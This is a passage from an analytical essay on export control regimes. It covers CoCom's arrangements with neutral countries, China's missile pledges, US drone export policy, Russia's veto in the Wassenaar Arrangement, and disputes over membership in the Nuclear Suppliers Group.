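India's experience with Russian engines shows how much such access can matter. After the 1993 settlement, the Indian government approved 3.35 billion rupees, about $108 million, to develop its own cryogenic engine. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reported that it hoped to test the engine by the end of 1998. For many years, however, India could fly its heavier satellite launcher only with the engines Russia had supplied, according to Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation*. Denying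 India the know-how therefore slowed its space programme, but it is much less clear that this slowed its missile development.

In December 2025, nine years after India joined the MTCR, Russia agreed to transfer all the technology for a more powerful rocket engine, the RD-191M, according to Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* (2025). The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi-cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) puts the RD-191's thrust at 200 to 220 tonnes, compared with 60 to 80 for the engine India now uses in the second stage of its largest rocket. India already has missiles that can carry nuclear warheads thousands of kilometres, so the Russian engine would probably help its satellite launches more than its arsenal.

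## Restraint without membership: Cold War third countries, China's missile pledges and armed drones

Several rocket makers joined the missile regime in exchange for satellite launches, trade or an end to sanctions. Other capable suppliers did not want to join a control group, or the members did not want them. In these cases, governments have tried to get the supplier to apply some of the group's controls without joining, in return for something, usually easier access to American technology. The group gives up less this way than by admitting the supplier, because an outsider cannot veto a new list entry. But the group also has fewer ways to find out whether the supplier is keeping its promise.

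### Neutral countries and CoCom in the 1950s

When CoCom, the Western embargo group, began work in 1949–50, Sweden and Switzerland refused to join because they thought membership was incompatible with neutrality. Both made many of the industrial goods that members would no longer sell to the Soviet bloc, and Czechoslovakia soon tried to buy embargoed goods through them. Jensen-Eriksen (2019) adds in *No room for neutrality?* that CoCom's European members were reluctant to restrict anything the communist countries could get elsewhere. Sales by neutral countries could therefore lead CoCom to embargo fewer goods, as well as supply the bloc with goods that were still embargoed.

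The United States pressured both countries by holding back exports to them. In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exporting Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. Washington wanted limits on Swedish-made goods too, so it restricted and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 the American ambassador reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official, that Sweden would avoid selling its own strategic goods to the Soviet bloc where possible.

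Switzerland first offered to hold its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases until July 1951, when the Swiss agreed orally to cut many of these exports to an "essential" level.

The Swiss first offered to cap sales at their past level. In the earlier example, supplier C sold 10 machines a year and could double that once A and B refused to sell. A cap would hold C at 10, so the buyer would get 10 machines instead of 20, and C would give up only sales it had not yet made. An outsider can accept such a cap much more easily than a full embargo.

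Finland and Austria had less freedom, because Finland bordered the Soviet Union and Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. CoCom countries let them buy what they needed for peacetime use and watched for diversion. Finnish officials quietly blocked re-exports of Western goods but would not stop sales of Finnish tankers and copper. CoCom removed many of these goods from its lists in 1954 and 1958, so the dispute faded without Finland giving way.

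Secrecy made these arrangements possible. The Swedish government told companies to refuse any order for listed goods that it had not approved, and to blame a shortage of capacity or raw materials. Formal membership would have exposed the policy. The historian Birgit Karlsson concluded that the United States cared more about the content of Swedish policy than its form, while Sweden cared more about the form.

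Because Sweden stayed outside CoCom, it had to prove repeatedly that it could be trusted. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead. Denmark, a CoCom member, could join other small members to block American proposals, but Sweden and Switzerland each dealt with the United States alone.

Neutral countries supplied about half of non-communist exports to communist Europe during the Korean War, and still nearly 40 percent at the end of the 1950s. These figures cover all goods, most of which nobody wanted to embargo, so they are weak evidence of how well the promises held. Switzerland ended its oral agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had loosened its own rules, but continued to restrict some trade.

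### Faster licences for matching controls

The neutral countries became a problem again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when the United States tightened controls on computers and telecommunications. In 1984 American officials warned Austria that it would be left with only "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it controlled re-exports better.

Congress added a reward the following year. Under section 5(k) of the amended Export Administration Act, a country outside CoCom with comparable controls would get the same American licensing treatment as a member. Officials called this "Gold Card" status. CoCom asked these "third countries", which were neither members nor targets, for five things:

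- documents that certified imports and confirmed their delivery
- control over re-exports of listed goods from CoCom countries
- control over exports of listed goods that the country made itself
- cooperation with checks on buyers before a licence and after shipment
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

Washington granted the benefits in stages as a country put these controls in place. The National Academies listed nine in 1991, including faster processing, broader licences and permission to re-export American goods without asking first. By July 1989 Switzerland and Finland had all of them except a licence for trade among CoCom members, which was still in draft. Sweden had three and Singapore had two. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989.

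Control over a country's own products was the hardest commitment to get. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) found that the European neutrals had agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries, but in most cases not their own products. This left a large gap, because a capable supplier matters to an embargo mainly for what it can make itself.

Finland is an example of how the United States tried to close this gap. In May 1985 the Finnish company Rauma-Repola agreed to build two research submersibles for the Soviet Union that could dive to six kilometres. The company had told the CIA about the project and heard no objection. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) suggests that American officials had doubted the steel hulls would work. In February 1986 Washington reversed its position, fearing that the Soviet navy could use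 the vessels to cut cables or remove the equipment that tracked its submarines, and then froze export licences for Finland.

The two governments settled the matter by exchanging letters in June 1987. Rauma-Repola could deliver the two submersibles late and with reduced performance, but it could accept no more Soviet orders for them. Finland's government maintained that it had no legal power over exports of Finnish technology, so the Confederation of Finnish Industries agreed to screen applications and warn the American embassy about sensitive sales. In return, Finland got nearly the same access to American technology as CoCom members had. The arrangement covered Finnish-made goods without a treaty, a public statement or Finnish membership in CoCom.

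Enforcement seems to have been fairly good by then. In 1979 the Finnish security police had thought that "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology passed through the country, but by the mid-1980s American officials repeatedly told the Finns they saw no substantial leaks. Sweden had more visible trouble. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that in one case a sophisticated American computer bound illegally for the Soviet Union was stopped at the port of Helsingborg an hour before shipment.

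An unofficial promise could also be hard to enforce in court. In 1991 Finland's supreme court cleared two businessmen of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union, because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules. They only had to pay fines for breaking Finnish export regulations.

The exchange depended almost entirely on the United States. The National Academies pointed out in 1991 that CoCom as a whole offered third countries no economic benefits and imposed no real penalty on those that refused. Most members rarely restricted ordinary dual-use sales to them. The arrangement worked because the neutrals badly needed American technology and many of their officials and industrialists wanted the embargo to succeed. Both advantages were weaker when American officials asked China to stop selling missile technology.

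### China's missile promises

China sold intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1987 and then supplied missile technology to Pakistan, Iran and others. The United States found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had sent Pakistan parts for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* notes that these sales broke Chinese promises and American law, but no treaty.

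The United States exchanged sanctions relief for a Chinese promise three times in ten years. The table draws on Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, and on later accounts by the Congressional Research Service (2003, 2005).

| Date | What China promised | What the United States gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 and February 1992 | To abide by the MTCR, at first tentatively | A waiver of the 1991 sanctions | New sanctions in August 1993 over M-11 parts for Pakistan |
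| October 1994 | To follow the guidelines and not export surface-to-surface missiles they control | An end to the 1993 sanctions | A 1995 agreement on satellite launches, then further disputes over missile exports |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls | A waiver of sanctions, satellite licences and talks on more launches | Sanctions in September 2001 after a Chinese company sent technology to Pakistan |

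The promises were also narrower than they sounded. The regime has guidelines on when to refuse a sale and an annex listing the items they cover. In 1996 the State Department described China as committed to both. But according to a 2000 Senate report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. A government that has not accepted the annex can decide for itself which parts count as missile parts. The 2000 promise covered ballistic missiles but did not mention cruise missiles or drones.

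China may have kept the most visible part of its pledges by no longer selling complete missiles. By 1996 the American government had not formally found that China had supplied any to anyone since the Saudi sale. However, the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* counts short-range missiles among China's transfers to Pakistan in the 1990s. Even if China did switch from missiles to parts and technical help, the improvement was mixed, because know-how lets a buyer build its own missiles and perhaps sell them to others.

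The United States had less leverage over China than over Sweden or Finland. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, wrote in 2004 that sanctions had limited effect because most of the Chinese firms they targeted did no business with Americans. Satellite launches were the main exception. A 1995 agreement allowed China to launch 15 American-built satellites to geostationary orbit by the end of 2001.

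But using launches to reward a missile exporter was risky. After three failed Chinese launches, the American companies Hughes and Loral gave China rocket design information without the required licences. A congressional report in 1999 concluded that this information had improved Chinese ballistic missiles.

China also learned from the repeated bargains that it could regain the benefits by repeating the promise. In the model of temptation described earlier, a supplier refuses a sale if the later loss outweighs the immediate gain, and a loss that lasts only until the next summit is small. The United States might have done better to release the satellite licences gradually as evidence of restraint built up, much as it had done with licensing benefits for the neutral countries.

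### Why China's application stalled

In August 2002 China published missile export regulations and a control list modelled on the MTCR's. It applied to join the regime in July 2004. The members met in Seoul that October but did not agree to admit it. An American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004) explained, "They're not there yet." In the weeks before the meeting the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for spreading missile technology.

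The members did not take up the application when they met in Madrid in September 2005. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge that China had improved, but all the members thought it still had to do more to block sensitive exports. China's control list was by then nearly identical to theirs, but Chinese officials applied it too narrowly when judging which dual-use goods could serve a missile programme, especially in Iran.

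Outsiders could not easily tell whether Beijing was unwilling or unable to stop its exporters. It published no figures on how many licences it refused and made little use of checks on buyers. Some customs posts, including one on the North Korean border, lacked basic scanning equipment. Either way, the members had reason to doubt that China would reliably stop its exporters, but training and equipment could help only if it was unable to.

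Zaborsky still favoured admission. He argued that exclusion would encourage China to keep selling, while joint space projects would give Chinese firms American business that they could lose. He also set out doubts that China might read the rules as narrowly as it had read its promises, obstruct decisions that needed consensus, or withhold information. Members had recently seen China sign a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan in May 2004, shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and so avoid the group's ban on such sales.

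Under the admission rule set out earlier, the members were probably right to hesitate, because they doubted that China would refuse more sales as a member, and joining would have given it a permanent veto. Russia's exports after 1995 had already shown that membership might change little. But waiting also had drawbacks. According to SIPRI, China lost interest in joining as its applications stalled. In 2014 a State Department official still described China's economy as the main source of high technology and materials for programmes in Iran and North Korea. In 2026 SIPRI suggested that members review the pending applications, partly in the hope of bringing China's growing national export controls back towards the shared lists.

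### Israel's promise and what outsiders miss

Israel also promised to follow the MTCR guidelines without joining, but its promise has caused far less dispute with Washington, perhaps partly because Israel depends more heavily on American weapons and money. Israel developed the Arrow, an interceptor slightly above the regime's main threshold, with American funding and could not sell it without American agreement. Sokolski (2002) reported in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* that the Pentagon was then considering whether to support a possible sale to India.

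Israel's record was imperfect. Sokolski named Israeli firms among those that had shared American technology with Russia and China. Israel also exports many drones, and its promise lets it decide case by case whether to export those below the threshold. Still, the contrast with China suggests that a supplier is more likely to keep its promise when it needs something from the other side every year than when it wants a particular set of sanctions lifted.

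Even a willing outsider has trouble matching members' refusals, because it does not receive their notices. Suppose a German official refuses a licence to export a guidance part to an Iranian trading company, and the company then tries to buy the part from a Chinese firm. Without the German notice, Chinese officials would see an ordinary order. The members would not routinely learn of Chinese refusals either, so a buyer turned down in Beijing could try a European supplier.

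In 2005 Chinese officials still relied mainly on foreign governments to discover illegal deals by Chinese firms. The United States could warn the officials privately, but each warning risked revealing how it had learned of the deal. Membership would not have removed that risk, since members also share their best intelligence only with close partners.

Outsiders have no say in the rules they promise to follow. When members changed the MTCR guidelines in 1993, it was unclear whether China's earlier promise covered the new version. Members can settle such questions among themselves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a dispute over a cruise missile that Britain and France sold to the UAE. Britain and France calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres, while the United States calculated it at altitude and got more than 400. In 2002 the members agreed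 on one method. Members can evidently interpret the rules in their own favour, as China did, but they have to defend their interpretation to the others and may have to accept a common one.

### Armed drones and the refused buyers

The MTCR's founders treated drones as a kind of cruise missile when they wrote their rules. The presumption of denial therefore applies to drones above the Category I threshold, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper. For most of the 2010s, the United States sold armed drones to only a few close allies, beginning with Britain.

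Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE could not get armed American drones, so they bought Chinese ones. Iraq, Egypt, Nigeria and others also bought from China, which delivered well over a hundred aircraft over the decade. In 2002, Sokolski had predicted that China would probably have a line of armed drones for export within 10 to 15 years, and warned that stricter enforcement among members would mainly raise the profits of suppliers outside the regime.

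Membership would not necessarily have stopped China from filling these refused orders. The CH-4 and the first Wing Loong, two of China's most widely exported armed drones, carry well under the 500-kilogram threshold, so a member could have approved the same sales after a case-by-case review. China's promises did not clearly forbid the sales either. The threshold restrained the United States more than its competitors because American firms made larger drones.

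The refusals still denied buyers something that Chinese drones did not provide. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 Reapers in the spring of 2025. It would have had little reason to request so many if it considered its Chinese drones a full replacement. However, buyers could already use Chinese drones to strike lightly armed opponents.

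The MTCR was only one reason for American caution. Kuramitsu reports that Washington held back large drones from Ukraine for fear that their technology would fall into enemy hands. Washington could have approved more exceptions under the guidelines, as it did for Britain.

### How Washington loosened its reading

In March 2018 the United States proposed that the members treat slower drones less strictly. They did not adopt the proposal, so in July 2020 Washington decided on its own to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they were in the less restricted Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as drones this would make easier to export. A Commerce Department rule followed in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional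 Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

US policy changed twice more in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration allowed more case-by-case approvals of Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls, as CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* describes. On 15 September the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. The MTCR does not cover aircraft with pilots, so the presumption of denial no longer applied to the drones at all.

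Supporters of the 2020 change argued that the rule had never suited these aircraft. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* called the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones, because they do not pose the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent. A slow propeller drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear bomb past air defences. But the argument would be just as strong if China had never sold a drone, so it does not explain why Washington acted when it did.

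Chinese competition explains the timing better. The American proposal came after several years of Chinese sales to American partners, and in 2025 an American official told Reuters that the new policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China". But Turkey belongs to the MTCR, and its best-known armed drone is also below the threshold, so admitting China to the regime would not have removed the competition the official complained about.

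American industry had its own reasons to want the change. As early as 2002, Sokolski noted that the United States was looking for foreign customers to help pay for its drones. In September 2025 the State Department told congressional committees that the new policy would open new markets, and the Saudi Reapers could form part of a $142 billion arms deal announced that May. ThePrint listed General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril as manufacturers that would benefit. The 2020 speed limit had done little to help the fast jet drones that Kratos and Anduril make, and these compete less directly with the propeller drones China sold in the 2010s.

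Some advocates also wanted allies to have more missiles, regardless of whether other countries were selling them. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that supplying selected countries with American missiles and drones is "part of the solution", and calls the September change modest. The January 2025 policy fits this motive best, since it covered missiles as well as drones and favoured trusted partners.

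Chinese sales were probably a main cause of the 2020 change, because they made refusal look futile and gave American manufacturers their best argument. They explain the 2025 changes less well, since those went well beyond the kinds of drone China had been selling. The 2020 change did less for sales than its supporters had hoped. Aviation Week's *An MTCR Change Without Substance* was sceptical from the start, and five years later ThePrint still described the UAE as struggling to get the best American drones.

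The United States has made it harder to ask others for restraint. Sokolski expected Russia to answer complaints about its missile exports by pointing to American sales of drones and missile defences. China could now give the same answer if it began exporting drones above the threshold, and it could also point out that the United States reinterpreted the guidelines without the other members' consent.

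## What a new member costs: vetoes, weaker rules and candidates left outside

Under the missile regime's consensus rule, each state that joins can block any later change to the control list or the membership, even a change that concerns goods it does not make. China and Israel promised to follow the regime's guidelines without joining, so they cannot block such changes.

Suppose each member of a group that decides by consensus would accept 99 of every 100 proposals, independently of the others. A group of seven would adopt 93 percent of proposals, and a group of 42, the present size of Wassenaar, would adopt about 66 percent. If one of the 42 accepted only one proposal in five, the figure would fall to 13 percent, because that member would block more proposals than the other 41 combined. Allies tend to agree with one another, so a group of 42 allies should adopt more than 66 percent of proposals.

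A new member also learns what the others know, including their denial notices. In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, opposed enlarging the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) partly for this reason. The Soviet Union was already a member, and he warned in a memo that enlargement would give it "direct access to Western suppliers' relations with Western consumers" (quoted in Hibbs 2017, *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Members can protect themselves by telling the group less, but then their allies in it learn less too.

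Some states also join without much interest in the group's purpose, or without the means to control their own firms. Beck argued in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2000) that Russia, Ukraine, Brazil and Argentina had joined for trade benefits. A spokesperson for Brazil's foreign ministry had called membership of the missile regime "a passport" to other countries' technologies. Beck thought such members could use the regimes' vague rules to justify selling almost any dual-use item to all but a few buyers.

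### Why Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar

According to NTI, CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, when Western governments also wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology. Ford, who was the American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation until 2021, describes two assumptions behind the new group in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022). Western governments believed rivalry among great powers had ended and the remaining danger came from a few "rogue" states. They also hoped former communist countries would adopt Western habits by working inside Western institutions.

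Including Russia also made practical sense. It had inherited most of the Soviet arms industry, so if a group controlling conventional weapons had excluded it, buyers could still have turned to a very large supplier outside the group.

The United States wanted Russia to agree to stop arming Iran before it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. In June 1995 Vice President Gore and Prime Minister Chernomyrdin signed a confidential memorandum in which Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to finish existing deliveries by the end of 1999. In return, the United States would support Russia as a founding member. Ford instead describes Russia's promise as a commitment not to sell Iran equipment for reprocessing plutonium. Late in 2000 Russia told the United States that it was withdrawing from the arms promise, but it kept its seat and its veto in Wassenaar.

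The United States had agreed to a permanent seat for Russia in exchange for a promise of restraint that Russia could withdraw. It might have done better to make the seat conditional on continued restraint, but Wassenaar has no procedure for suspending a member.

Wassenaar membership did not noticeably restrain Russian arms sales in the early years. Beck reported in 2000 that Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria had large stocks of surplus weapons and would sell them to almost anyone. Despite American concern, they had supplied small arms, tanks and MiG-29 fighters to war-torn African states such as Ethiopia and Eritrea. Other members were not very strict either. The Middle East was buying 39.5 percent of the arms traded internationally, mostly from Wassenaar countries.

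Wassenaar's founders also changed what a veto could do. In CoCom, members could export the most sensitive goods only with everyone's consent, so one objection stopped a sale. In Wassenaar, one objection stops a new control, which leaves each government free to let its firms sell the item until all members agree to control it.

### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Wassenaar meets in private, so outsiders cannot see who objected to a proposal. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said that Russia "is reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) said more directly that the regimes made few list changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour after its attack on Ukraine.

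SIPRI reports that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Its members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and many later adopted such controls separately.

Russia has not blocked every change. At their December 2025 meeting, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, equipment for surveying the seabed, parachutes and paragliders, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* suggests that Russia stays and sometimes cooperates because membership gives it status, helps it make sure the group is not directed against it, and lets it veto proposals that would harm its security or economy.

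Part of the delay has other causes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) notes that the pandemic kept the full membership from meeting between 2019 and late 2022. New entries also took years even before the war. The United States has also become less active. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments.

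The other members cannot remove Russia. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and CSIS points out that any expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Trying to expel Russia might also drive out other members that disliked the precedent. Replacing the arrangement would be difficult too, because many countries' laws rely on its lists.

Russia is a major supplier of some goods that Wassenaar covers, such as combat aircraft, but not of advanced chipmaking machines or quantum computers. It can veto controls on any of them. Under the admission rule described earlier, the benefit of a new member depends on what it can sell, but that member can block controls on any goods the group might want to cover. A group with a very long control list therefore takes a larger risk with each new member than a group that controls only missiles.

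### The same controls, one country at a time

Since 2023, like-minded members have adopted many of the missing controls in their national law. The table's 2023 entry comes from the Commission's white paper, and its 2024 entries come from CSIS.

| Date | State | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | Spain | Quantum computing, additive manufacturing and other emerging technologies |
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
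| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors and additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Semiconductors and quantum technologies |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, a new transistor design and additive manufacturing |
| 3 October 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

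Japan and the Netherlands adopted national controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* also names Germany, Finland and Sweden as EU states with national lists of emerging technologies.

The American rule of September 2024 gave other governments a reason to match it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, so American firms could send them the newly controlled items without applying for a licence each time. CSIS counted 11 eligible countries: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for all of them. The United States had offered neutral countries a similar exchange in the 1980s, but most of the countries it rewarded in 2024 were already members of the regime.

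National controls leave gaps because they apply only to goods leaving the EU, not to goods moving between member states. The white paper describes a Spanish firm that cannot export a product directly to a buyer outside the EU. The firm could sell it to a customer in a member state without that control, and the customer could then legally export it. The buyer would still get the product, but Spain would lose the direct sale.

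EU law allows, but does not require, a member state to apply controls from another's published list. Some states have no legal power to do so. Most of those that were applying the published controls, or planned to, used catch-all measures, under which officials tell individual exporters that they need a licence, so other exporters might never hear of the control. A state that refuses a sale because of another state's list must notify the other EU governments, but it does not have to report sales it allows.

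The Commission wanted to put the blocked items on the common EU list, which binds all 27 states. But under EU rules, it could update the list quickly only to reflect commitments that states had accepted in the international regimes or by treaty. Any other change required new legislation from the European Parliament and the national governments.

To get around the problem, the states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted extra commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar had not listed the items. The Commission adopted the additions on 8 September, and they took effect on 15 November. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* lists quantum computers and their cooling systems, lithography and etching equipment, advanced programmable chips, metal 3D printers and special heat-resistant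 coatings. Less than three weeks after the additions took effect, Wassenaar's members finished their annual meeting with the revisions on lasers and parachutes.

Russia's veto therefore delayed these controls in Europe but did not prevent them. About two and a half years passed between Spain's list and the common EU list, roughly as long as Wassenaar often takes to agree on an entry when there is no crisis. The veto did more damage by limiting which countries were covered, because national controls apply only in the states that adopt them, while a new Wassenaar entry would have committed all 42 members, including India and Turkey. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel also follow the arrangement's lists.

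A government that acts outside the regime also loses some political protection, because it cannot tell an angry customer that it is only applying an international list. The white paper warned that allies were pressing states with special technological strengths to adopt controls, and that the countries affected by those controls could threaten retaliation.

According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states adopted controls in 2025 that had been proposed in the regimes but blocked, though nobody made a significant effort to dismantle the regimes. At Wassenaar, technical experts from many countries can still work out what a control list entry should cover, and their governments can adopt it nationally if Russia blocks it.

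### China's reactors for Pakistan

China joined the NSG in 2004. The group had required full-scope safeguards since 1992, so members were not supposed to sell reactors to a country like Pakistan, which keeps some of its nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. China had already sold Pakistan two reactors for Chashma. Hibbs reports that when China joined, it told the group it would continue to supply fuel for those reactors but did not disclose plans to sell more.

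In 2006 Pakistani officials said China intended to sell more reactors but would wait to announce them until a nuclear agreement between the United States and India took effect. In 2010 China said it would export two more, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. It told the group that an older agreement with Pakistan covered them, which would exempt them from the 1992 rule. The United States disputed this, and China never showed the other members a contract that proved its claim. China later built reactors at Karachi too, and the group as a whole stopped pursuing the matter.

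Inspectors have access to the Chinese-built reactors. The concern is that outside help with civilian power frees Pakistan's own engineers, money and uranium for its weapons programme, and that the sales remove a reason for it to open its other facilities to inspection.

Russia had set a precedent. It claimed that a 1988 agreement with India, signed before the safeguards rule, allowed it to sell India power reactors. The United States asked for proof that the agreement included a commercial contract, but Russia provided none and the sale went ahead. In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under an exception for urgent safety needs. Almost every other member thought this broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended the supply in 2004. When it used the same exception again in 2006, it met little opposition.

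By then the United States wanted an exception of its own. It had announced in 2005 that it would negotiate a nuclear trade agreement with India, and it needed the NSG to lift the full-scope safeguards condition. It first considered criteria that any similar country might meet. But the United States, France and Russia hoped to sell reactors to India, and they insisted on an exception for India alone. The group agreed in September 2008, after American diplomats pressed reluctant governments.

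China was therefore not the only member to weaken the group's rules. Russia had already stretched them, and the United States had them changed for a country it wanted as a partner. The United States sought the other members' consent, while Russia and China relied on interpretations that the others could not overrule. Even so, the 2008 exception made it harder to condemn China for helping its own partner.

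China's NSG membership does not seem to have stopped any reactor sale to Pakistan. China might have sold more, or on looser terms, if it had stayed outside, but Hibbs describes its nuclear trade with Pakistan growing after 2008. The admission rule's r was probably low for Pakistan, the buyer that mattered most to China, though it may have been higher for other buyers.

Membership has also limited how strict the group's rules can become. Ford reports that members have failed to agree on requiring an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for all nuclear supply rather than only for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States and Japan insist on it, but China, Russia and South Korea do not, which gives their reactor builders an advantage with buyers who want fewer inspections. In the 1970s, France similarly would join only if the group dropped full-scope safeguards.

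A veto can also protect the rules. Hibbs thought the consensus requirement might, at least for a time, deter suppliers who wanted to weaken the guidelines. China can stop the group from tightening its rules, but it needs every other member's consent to loosen them.

### Why India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China belongs to none of the three regimes that admitted India between 2016 and 2018. India is still outside the NSG, where China has a veto.

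The NSG has considered India's membership since 2011. Some governments were reluctant because India has nuclear weapons and has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2016 the Obama administration pressed hard for a decision before it left office, and Hibbs thinks it may have overcome nearly all of this reluctance by the end of that year. Meanwhile, China's position had hardened.

China has given several reasons over the years. In the 2000s it called for "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean that Pakistan should get whatever India got. By 2015 it was saying it would not help India into the NSG while the United States kept China out of the missile regime. Later its foreign ministry demanded that India first join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, but India will not give up its arsenal to do so.

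Some members and senior Indian diplomats think the real reason is rivalry. Membership would strengthen India's claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which China opposes. It could also help India compete with China in selling nuclear power plant equipment. These motives are plausible, but the treaty objection also has substance. The group has long asked buyers to accept inspections that India refuses at its military sites, and the treaty's supporters worry that admitting India would reward it for building weapons outside the treaty.

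However, France belonged to the group for 17 years before it joined the NPT. One difference is that the treaty recognises France, but not India, as a nuclear-weapon state. But if the group's purpose is to control supply, the important question is what India might export and to whom.

Ford argues that India has a large nuclear sector and that the group should bring its future exports under formal controls. The concern is reasonable, but admitting India would bring little immediate gain. When Hibbs wrote in 2017, India had announced no concrete plans to export power reactors, and it had already promised the United States in 2005 to follow the group's guidelines. The 2008 exception also lets India import most of what it wants, so the members have less to offer it. Membership would mainly give India status, a vote and perhaps a larger part in the nuclear supply chain.

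Pakistan has asked for equal treatment from the start. An article in South Asian Voices argues that the group should write membership criteria for nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, based on how well their export laws match its guidelines, and let in any state that meets them. It points out that Pakistan's control lists already take those guidelines into account.

Good control lists may not be enough if a government doesn't enforce them. Abdul Qadeer Khan's sales of Pakistani centrifuge technology are the best reason both to want Pakistan under strict controls and to doubt that its government would enforce them. If admitted, India and Pakistan would also gain a say over rules that apply to their own purchases.

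The order in which India and Pakistan join also matters, because if India joined first, it could veto Pakistan indefinitely. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, got India to agree in principle not to do this, but his plan did not persuade China. By then many members doubted that China was serious about admitting Pakistan, because China's demand that India sign the NPT would logically exclude Pakistan as well.

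In 2022 Ford described the group as "quite stalemated" over India. The members had admitted China in 2004 to bring in a large supplier, and China now uses its veto to keep out India, another potential large supplier. They could not have foreseen this, because the United States and India did not announce their nuclear talks until 2005.

### Exporters only, everyone, or smaller groups

*Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?* (2004), a University of Georgia study, proposes limiting membership to active exporters. It examines the missile regime and the NSG and finds that many members have no relevant programmes, civilian or military, and nothing to export. It argues that mixing suppliers and non-suppliers is counterproductive in a group that needs everyone's consent.

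Limiting the group to active exporters would probably speed up decisions, since there would be fewer governments to persuade. But it would not have prevented any of the main disputes in this section, because Russia and China are both active exporters, as were the United States and France when they wanted an exception for India. Exporters also have the strongest commercial reasons to resist a new control. And the group would lose members that have little to sell but can stop smugglers from using their ports.

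Other governments want much wider participation. In 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that criticised "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and favoured universal agreements on proliferation. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* reports that 88 states voted for it, including Russia and South Africa, which both belong to three of the regimes the resolution implicitly criticised.

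Opening the regimes to every country would answer the charge that they are cartels, but it would also give a veto to the buyers they try to refuse. The Elcano Royal Institute considers universal membership unfeasible and suggests that governments outside the regimes could instead endorse a statement of principles in return for benefits such as technology or investment. More governments would then accept the rules without gaining a veto.

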